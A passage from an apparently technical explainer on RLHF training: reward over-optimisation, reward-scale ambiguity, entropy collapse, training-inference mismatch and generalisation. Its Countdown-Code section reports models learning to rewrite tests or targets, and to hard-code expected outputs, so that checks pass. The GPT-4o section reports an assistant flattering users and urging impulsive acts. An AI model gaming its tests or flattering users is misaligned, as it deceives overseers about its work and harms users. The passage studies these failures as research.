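and for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and returns to its starting level at d ≈ 12.2. The proxy score rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from it.

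Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so quality fell more slowly, and more comparisons also helped. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance from the initial policy. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

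Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses that score 2 points higher then raises true reward by 1 point on average, because half of the extra score is noise. For true reward to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change as responses move away from the training data. This could happen with length if longer answers were better among the responses that labellers compared, but not among the much longer ones that the policy later produces.

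Later work has extended these curves in two directions. The paper on direct alignment found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, so removing that model does not remove the problem. And Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of comparison data limits the achievable gain, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best possible gain grows roughly as

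√min(log M, K)

Once K, the distance from the initial policy, exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. In experiments across that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, this formula fitted the peak gold reward well, though log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train policies or use human preferences.

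Their theory also suggests why one KL penalty may not suit every domain. In the full bound, log M becomes log(1 + 2pM), where p is the share of candidate responses that are relevant to a given prompt and reflects how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit on useful KL divergence is 13.3 if p is 1, but 8.7 if p is 0.01. A policy could therefore still be improving in a domain with many relevant comparisons after it has passed the limit in a domain with few.

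### Why scores from different prompts have no common scale

It would be convenient to find such a domain by looking for low rewards, but human comparisons do not give the scores a common zero point, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x turns the formula into

exp(r(x, A) + c(x)) / [exp(r(x, A) + c(x)) + exp(r(x, B) + c(x))]

The factor exp(c(x)) appears in every term, so it cancels and leaves the original probability. The developer cannot determine c(x) from comparisons, however many they collect, and c(x) can take a different value for every prompt.

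Suppose a reward model scores a good response to a coding prompt 6.2 and a poor one 5.2, and scores a good summary 1.1 and a poor one 0.1. In both cases it predicts that people choose the better response 73% of the time. Another reward model could score the coding responses 1.2 and 0.2, give the summaries the same scores as before, and fit the data equally well. The poor code scores 4.1 points higher than the good summary under the first model but 0.9 points lower under the second.

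This arbitrary constant does not change which policy has the highest average reward, because every policy answers the same prompts and receives the same constants. But it can make comparisons of scores across prompts misleading. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 3, or gives extra training to the lowest-scoring domain, may be responding only to differences in the constants.

Subtracting the reference model's average score on the same prompt removes the constant. If the reference model averages 5.7 on the coding prompt and 0.6 on the summary, and the trained policy averages 6.0 and 1.6, the policy has gained 0.3 on code and 1.0 on the summary. Judged by raw scores, code would have seemed the stronger domain. This normalisation helps when comparing improvement from a shared starting point. It can't show that the policy is now equally good at both tasks, since the reference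 model may already have been excellent at code and poor at summaries.

A gain of one point may mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and found that the relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. Replacing each score with its percentile among the reference model's responses puts every prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can make trivial differences look large, as can GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Both methods preserve the order of the scores, so neither can fix a reward model that scores the wrong response higher. Comparing quality across domains still requires a measure from outside the reward model.

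### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a reward signal in a widely used assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

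OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the mistake on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

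A made-up example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. The frank response scores higher overall when ratings have less than about 36% of the weight. Above that, the flattering response scores higher, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been asked to check for sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so they could miss the same problems as the new reward signal. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, and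 later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

The two accounts are candid, but neither reports an experiment that removes one change at a time. They are strong evidence that the mixture of rewards was at fault, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were the main cause.

### How well do the remedies work?

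One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues calculate from their curves that splitting a run into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would raise it from about 1.8 to 4.3 at the same distance. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

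Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary response 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9, and a strange one 3.0, 2.6 and 0.1. The strange response has the higher average, but the ordinary one gets the higher reward if the policy receives the lowest of the three scores. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers that found such ensembles helpful. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who wrote one of these papers, state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can all learn to favour longer responses, in which case their agreement is not evidence of quality.

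Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues regularised a reward model by paraphrasing every response in the training data and penalising the model for scoring the original and the paraphrase differently. The table compares how often this model and one with standard training ranked pairs correctly, before and after the edits in reWordBench.

| Domain | Standard, original text | Standard, edited text | Regularised, original text | Regularised, edited text |
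|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and arithmetic | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Regularisation made the reward model more robust to edits, including kinds it had not trained on, but less accurate on the original text in every domain. In the safety domain, it was also less accurate on the edited text. When the researchers used each of the two reward models to choose among 64 responses, or to select examples for further SFT, a language-model judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of cases. They did not test it in reinforcement learning, where a policy has more opportunity to find the remaining errors.

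Causal methods are meant to teach the reward model which features make a response better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes this approach. These methods generally add training pairs that differ in a feature that matters, such as accuracy, and pairs that differ only in one that doesn't, such as formatting. Results from Singhal and colleagues suggest that adding well-chosen comparisons can be better than removing data. Augmenting the WebGPT comparisons lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5%.

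Developers can also target weak domains. *RM-OPD* changed how much each domain contributed to the reward model's training. This raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 73.9% on code and from 76.1% to 78.6% on safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged.

Written rubrics replace the single overall judgement with a list of criteria, such as whether a payment reminder names the right invoice and avoids threats. A language model then grades the response on each one. This makes the standard visible and easy to correct. LMUnit, which scores responses against written criteria, had the best factuality score among the leading models in RewardBench 2, at 87.2%, but scored only 54.4% on precise instructions. The grader is still a model that can make mistakes on unfamiliar responses, and Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the evaluators that a policy can learn to exploit.

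### Checkable rewards can be hacked too

An automatic check avoids many of these problems, since an answer's length or flattery doesn't change whether its sum is correct. But Wang and colleagues point out that when only the final answer is checked, a sound argument and a lucky guess with an invented justification earn the same reward if both reach the right answer. A model that can change the test itself may be able to earn the reward even with a wrong answer.

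In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simple environment to study this. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, as in the game Countdown. It receives two files that it can edit, one containing the problem and the other the test. It can solve the problem by filling in a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target to something easier or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewards any solution that passes the test in the file. The researchers separately check each answer against the original problem, so they know exactly how often the model cheats.

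Of eight models trained with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game. The researchers then repeated the experiment with those six after SFT on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way of filtering such data, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of attempts. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever did, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

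The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, an automated monitor judged 4% to be cheating before this training and 41% after it. The model used a different method here, writing the expected outputs directly into its code. Other studies have found that reward hacking can spread to wider misconduct.

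The most effective remedy was to remove the cheating examples before SFT. Qwen2.5-7B then almost never cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the highest rate in any condition. Instructions not to tamper with the test also suppressed cheating, but the stricter version reduced honest success to zero. Deducting reward for detected cheating worked better, cutting the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. A program can detect cheating in this environment by comparing the files before and after, because every way of cheating requires editing one of them, but few of an assistant's other tasks have such a reliable sign of tampering.

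## Why do reward-driven training runs become unstable or collapse?

Over-optimisation leaves a policy that is fluent but good at the wrong thing. A training run can also collapse, with the policy losing abilities it had at the start. SFT rarely fails this way because its training data is fixed.

Suppose one bad SFT update makes an assistant's payment reminders repetitive. The next batch still contains well-written reminders, and imitating them corrects the fault. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the next batch itself, so that batch is repetitive too. If every response in it scores badly, the policy has no better examples to learn from. If the reward model scores repetition highly, the next update makes the fault worse.

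To test how much this loop matters, Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on Countdown puzzles using responses from a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. When the copy stayed fixed, training was stable with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, which amounts to SFT on the correct answers. When they refreshed the copy from the trained model after every update, the same rewards were the least stable of the three schemes tested. A model can safely imitate a flawed but fixed source, but errors can compound if the source changes along with the model.

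### What PPO's clipping does

PPO collects a batch of rollouts and usually takes several gradient steps on it. For each token, it calculates the ratio r of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch began. It also estimates the advantage A, which is how much better than expected things turned out after that token. PPO then maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it is within the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows what happens to a token whose probability was 0.20 when the batch began.

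| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Value PPO uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| +2 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.26 | 1.30 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |

With a positive advantage, the value stops rising once the probability passes 0.24, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. With a negative advantage, the same happens below 0.16. In the last row, the token has become more likely despite its negative advantage, so PPO uses the unclipped value and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

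Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy, but not how much the policy can change over many batches. Each batch starts from the new probabilities, so a token that becomes 20% more likely in each of 20 batches ends up 38 times as likely. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, because every ratio of new to old probability is still exactly 1, so it gives no protection in runs that take only one step per batch.

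Clipping also can't correct a wrong advantage. In classic RLHF, the advantage depends on the critic's estimate of the reward. If a response gets a reward of 1.4 and the critic's estimate is 1.0, the advantage is +0.4. If the estimate is wrongly 2.0, the advantage is −0.6, and PPO makes a good response less likely. GRPO avoids this error because it has no critic.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, PPO came to dominate early large-scale RLHF because it could use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifted. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) was an early attempt to work out which details of PPO matter. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the 2023 paper attributed PPO's success to constraints on the policy, such as clipping and KL penalties,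 and introduced a more stable variant called PPO-max.

### Curves that reveal a failing run

The reward can keep rising while the text degenerates into stock phrases or repetition, so engineers also read samples and track the KL divergence from the reference model, which often climbs steeply in such a run. When the critic is failing, the gap between predicted and actual rewards becomes large or erratic.

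Responses can grow uncontrollably long during training. In *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the average response length of two models trained on mathematics with automatic checks rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out problems collapsed around step 300. Its gradient norm, the overall size of the computed adjustments, also grew. This norm should shrink as a model masters its training problems, so the researchers took the growth as a sign that noise was overwhelming the learning signal.

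### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At each position, it is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. In entropy collapse, this number falls so low that the policy gives nearly the same response every time.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, describes a run in which entropy fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. Very high entropy is also a problem because it makes text incoherent.

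Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy. Suppose two possible tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%. Raising the first to 97% lowers entropy from 0.20 to 0.13, whereas raising the second to 7% increases it to 0.25. Because the policy mostly samples likely tokens, most of the tokens that training reinforces are already likely.

Several experiments with automatic checks support this explanation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the collapse, and that more severe collapse was associated with poorer calibration. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high confidence. In three models, entropy fell under ordinary training but rose when the researchers left these tokens out.

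The clipping rule can add to the problem by limiting how much rare tokens can gain. With a limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 90% can rise to 100%, but one at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. DAPO uses a higher upper limit, such as 1.28, to let rare tokens rise further. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists the clipping threshold among the main influences on entropy, along with the number of updates made on old rollouts and the diversity of the training data.

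A policy that has found the right answer should be confident in it, but low entropy can also stall learning, because near-identical rollouts tend to earn the same reward and so give GRPO no signal. The policy may also lose methods it needs for other problems. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prompted models to use particular strategies and found that these became harder to elicit as training went on. They also proved that the main objectives used with automatic checks gradually concentrate probability on one strategy, while good accuracy requires several. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, all the standard methods they tested eventually collapsed, but their own method, which prevents any one strategy from dominating the updates, did not.

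### The KL penalty as a stabiliser

Unlike clipping, which restarts with every batch, the KL penalty always compares the policy with the same frozen reference model. It therefore limits the total distance travelled. It also changes which policy is best. For a given prompt x, the policy with the highest total reward satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / η)

where π_ref is the reference model and η the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two payment reminders, which the reward model scores 1.4 and 1.3. With no penalty, the best policy always writes the first. With η at 0.1, it writes the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. The penalty thus preserves variety where the difference in reward is small, which is also where the reward model is most likely to have the order wrong.

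*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long training runs with GRPO, a KL penalty helped maintain entropy and prevented runaway divergence from the reference model. A bonus for high entropy also worked when the researchers switched it on and off to hold entropy near a target, but the target needed careful tuning.

The penalty's main drawback is that it makes new behaviour harder to learn. With η at 0.1, a response that the reference model gives one time in a million must score about 1.3 points higher to become as likely as one it gives half the time. This matters most on difficult prompts, where good answers are already rare. The developer must also run the reference model throughout training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty may do no more to prevent over-optimisation than stopping training early. Some developers therefore drop the penalty when an automatic check supplies the reward,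 as Zhang and colleagues did. Others vary its strength by data group.

### When the same weights give different probabilities

In most large systems, the policy that generates the rollouts differs slightly from the policy being trained, though this section has so far treated them as the same. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers use an inference engine such as vLLM, which is built for fast text generation, and compute the gradients in a separate training engine. Both engines load the same weights but often assign different probabilities to the same token.

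This training-inference mismatch arises because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The training and inference engines add numbers in different orders, and inference engines often use less precise formats to save time.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch is enough to ruin a run by removing it. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that performs the same operations in the same order as the training engine and so produces exactly the same probabilities. They then trained models on automatically checked mathematics problems, using either VeXact or vLLM for inference.

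The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534.

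In one rollout from another model, the inference engine generated "that" after "The problem states", while the training engine assigned a higher probability to a colon and a new line. The two engines assigned almost the same probability to most tokens, so the rare disagreements probably matter more than the average difference.

The researchers also tested GRPO with PPO-style clipping on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, the reward depended on which engine supplied the old probability in the clipped ratio. When the training engine recalculated that probability, the reward fell to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. When the inference engine supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a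 Llama model.

Clipping does not correct mismatches between the inference and training engines. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.05. If the training engine supplies both probabilities in the ratio, the ratio starts at 1 and does not show the disagreement. If the inference engine supplies the old probability, the ratio is correct, but the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the policy. In a check on ten early steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the sign of their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

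Standard monitoring also missed the first failure. In the run where the training engine recalculated the old probabilities, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

### How small errors accumulate

Marek and Ryabinin offer a mathematical explanation for the collapse. Each sampled token pushes the weights in the direction that would make that token more likely. Averaged over the training engine's own probabilities, these pushes cancel out. Averaged over the inference engine's probabilities, they do not. The expected update then has two parts:

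average reward × average push + covariance of reward and push

Only the covariance reflects which tokens led to good results. The first part, drift, pulls the policy towards the inference engine's version of it, whether or not that version is better. The inference engine then loads the new weights and adds its error again, so the version the policy is pulled towards keeps changing.

If this is right, removing drift should prevent the collapse. Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centring, subtracts the average push at every token. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model while making the inference engine less and less precise. With an 8-bit format, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also cut the engine's stored intermediate results to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52%.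 In the harshest setting, score centring reached 30%, the next best method 12% and all others less than 5%.

These settings were deliberately extreme, to produce failures in short runs. Other groups disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Marek and Ryabinin cite one group that found 8-bit rollouts stable with a simple correction, and another whose runs diverged even though it used more precise rollouts and tried to minimise the mismatch. They suggest that a mild mismatch does the same damage as a severe one but takes longer, which would explain both results.

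Score centring is less effective when the policy has moved far from the one that generated the rollouts, as happens when long tasks finish several updates after they began. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the rollouts, instead of from the original reference model. The combined method did best on all six agent tasks in the researchers' final tests.

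### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and the output may change substantially.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a mixture-of-experts model routes the same text differently in the inference and training engines. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, then ran the same text through the training engine. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the inference and training engines was 0.0015, compared with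 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

Router replay records which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses during generation and makes the training engine use the same ones. This halved the divergence between generation and training. In one set of runs on automatically checked mathematics, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 60, and GRPO with a standard correction for the mismatch collapsed at step 105. With router replay, training remained stable for all 180 steps, and the best average score rose from 62.2 to 71.8. On a software engineering task with many rounds of tool use, GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps with a best score of 31.8%, while a run with replay stayed stable and reached 38.6%. Replay added about 3.5% to the time per token.

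The researchers reported the best score from each run, so runs that later collapsed look better in the comparison than they would if judged by their final scores. Routing between experts can't be the whole explanation for instability, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the VeXact experiments had no experts and also became unstable.

### Correcting or avoiding the unreliable tokens

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's. If the training engine assigns a token a probability of 0.05 and the inference engine assigns it 0.10, the token gets a weight of 0.5, which corrects for the inference engine producing it twice as often. But if the inference engine's probability is 0.001, the weight is 50 and the token can dominate the update.

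Developers therefore usually cap the weights, often at 2, but the cap needs care. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, trained on school mathematics with automatic checks. They propose a cap that depends on the training engine's probability p for the token:

1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

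The variable cap limits the weight to 3.07 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.23 for one with a probability of 90%. The same disagreement between the engines changes the weight more for unlikely tokens, so a fixed cap mainly limits the weights of those tokens. On the smallest model, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 31.0% with no correction, 32.5% with exact weights, 31.4% with a fixed cap of 2 and 34.8% with the variable cap. A fixed cap of 1.13 ruined training, and accuracy was only 8.9%. On the other two models, the variable cap beat no correction by less than 2 percentage points.

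Vocabulary pruning avoids the least reliable tokens. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if rounding changes each of the model's raw scores by at most a small amount e, the log of a token's probability p changes by at most about 2e(1 − p). If e is 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with 99% probability and almost 0.02 for one with 1%. Inference engines also tend to overestimate the probability of the rare tokens they sample, so the errors add up over a long response instead of cancelling out.

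The method removes any token whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and automatically checked mathematics, training collapsed early without correction but was stable with pruning. Adding a form of importance sampling to the pruning raised the competition score to 26.55% above the uncorrected run's peak.

Combining methods can also work nearly as well as removing the mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, a run that capped individual weights and discarded whole responses with too much disagreement closely matched the run with identical engines. But the researchers knew this only because they could compare the two runs, and discarding responses can waste useful data.

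### Numerical fault or optimisation problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is an optimisation problem, because its size depends on how training proceeds, whereas the remedies above treat it as a numerical fault to remove or correct. In their 4-billion-parameter run, the mismatch between the engines grew sharply at about the time accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth suppressed the mismatch without any change to the engines. Most importance corrections only delayed the collapse, but one that capped token weights prevented it. Switching to a number format with finer resolution did not help.

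Smaller updates are safer because halving the learning rate roughly halves the useful progress but quarters the damage from noise. A low rate throughout would slow early training, so Zhang and colleagues use the surge in response length as a warning of when to lower it. Their theoretical limit on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so responses three times as long could have up to nine times the error. They first halve the rate at about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, then keep halving it at the same interval until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This stabilised both models they tested. In the smaller model, where the surge came at about step 110, waiting until step 250 only postponed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, so other models may need a different one.

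The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The VeXact experiments are the stronger evidence about the cause, because they changed only the inference engine and the collapse disappeared. A lower learning rate also prevents collapse, which shows that large updates amplify the mismatch but not that they create it. The failure of the finer number format doesn't settle the matter either, because the format reduces rounding errors without eliminating them. A clearer test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' run at the original learning rate with identical engines. If the run still collapsed, the mismatch could not be the only cause.

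Liang, Tang and colleagues argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) that both sides overlook the developer's goal, which is to improve the policy in the inference engine. Users receive their responses from that engine, so an update that improves the policy only in the training engine doesn't help them. In the researchers' tests with 8-bit rollouts, neither a form of importance sampling nor learning-rate decay kept training stable to the end. Their method corrects each update, loads it into the inference engine and uses fresh responses to estimate whether the improvement survived. If not, it restores the previous weights. On a 4-billion-parameter model, training with this method was stable and averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 65.7% for learning-rate decay and 64.4% for ordinary GRPO.

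The method's benefit did not come simply from making fewer updates. In a separate comparison, training still collapsed when 67% of updates were rejected at random, but not when 53.5% were rejected on the basis of the test.

### What should carry over to human feedback

Nearly all the measurements of entropy collapse and training-inference mismatch above come from training with automatic checks (RLVR), mostly on mathematics. The mechanisms should apply to RLHF too, though perhaps with different severity.

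Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely, and this can happen whether the reward comes from a reward model or an automatic check. The KL penalty normally used in RLHF should slow the fall. But losing variety may matter more for an assistant than for a mathematics model, because there are many good ways to write a summary or a payment reminder.

The mismatch arises before anyone scores the response, so it affects any RLHF system with two engines. Drift also depends on the average reward, and this could make it worse in RLHF because the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score enlarges the drift when the engines disagree, though it doesn't change the expected update when they agree. Subtracting an accurate critic's estimate at each token would cancel the drift on average, so PPO with a good critic may be less vulnerable than GRPO, which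 subtracts a single average for the whole response. None of the mismatch experiments above tested this with human preferences.

Short responses probably protect many conversational assistants from instability. In Singhal and colleagues' RLHF experiments, responses to general questions averaged 230 tokens after training, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192. The limit on the gradient error grows with the square of response length, so it is more than 1,000 times as large at 8,192 tokens as at 230. An assistant that learns from forty-step tasks with tools loses this protection, even if people judge the results.

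## Does reward-based tuning carry over to new inputs better than imitation does?

SFT avoids most of the instability described above, so reinforcement learning is worth using only if it gives better results. A common argument for reinforcement learning is that it generalises better to new inputs. Good evidence supports this, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which examples the SFT model imitates.

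### A comparison based on human preferences

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to compare SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. The reward models were trained on human preferences.

The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts, then tested on new Reddit posts and on news articles. The instruction-following models were tested on two out-of-distribution sets. AlpacaEval mixes instructions from several other datasets. Sequential Instructions is harder because each request has several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 judged how often each model's response beat a reference response.

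RLHF beat SFT on both summarisation and instruction following, in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on instructions. The generalisation gap was about the same for all three methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, and was much smaller for RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as inputs differ more from the training data, which would help explain why users prefer RLHF models.

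The two measures can disagree because a method that adds ten points everywhere wins every comparison and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap also depends on the judge. To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers had people rate summaries of 25 inputs from each test set. The table shows how often each model beat the reference summary.

| Judge | Model | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
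| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| People | RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 points |
| People | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

SFT has the larger gap when GPT-4 is the judge, but RLHF does when people are. With so few inputs, neither result is reliable, but the disagreement is a reason not to judge a method by its gap alone. On individual comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about 70% of the time.

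### Why the outputs become more alike

RLHF clearly reduced variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and scored how much they differed. In a second set of experiments, with a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the score for varied wording among summaries of the same post fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and the score for varied meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Summaries of different posts still differed as much as before, but in the smallest OPT model their score for varied wording fell from 0.86 to 0.69.

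Some loss of variety follows from the objectives. SFT trains a model to reproduce the spread of its examples, which come from many writers. Reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring responses and relies on the KL penalty to preserve variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 1, however, repeated summaries of the same post became more alike and generally worse. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts more variety as the coefficient rises, so training probably did not reach that policy.

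This loss of variety is partly a benefit for a user who wants the same answer every time, but it is a drawback for writing stories or generating varied attacks to test another model.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same drop in diversity in newer models and partly reversed it. Their method gives the policy a bonus for unlikely tokens that lead to text a small predictor network predicts poorly. As the predictor learns, familiar text no longer receives the bonus. In summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, the share of distinct word sequences was 0.35 after SFT, 0.23 after ordinary RLHF and 0.29 with the bonus, and the reward rose slightly. The bonus helped much less on Gemma-7B, where the share was 0.36 after SFT, 0.12 after ordinary RLHF and 0.14 with the bonus.

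### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The strongest claim for reinforcement learning comes from experiments with automatic checks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24, and V-IRL, a navigation task in which it must follow directions through city streets.

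Each test changed one thing from training. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Navigation used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards. Every run started from a model that had already had some SFT, then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation.

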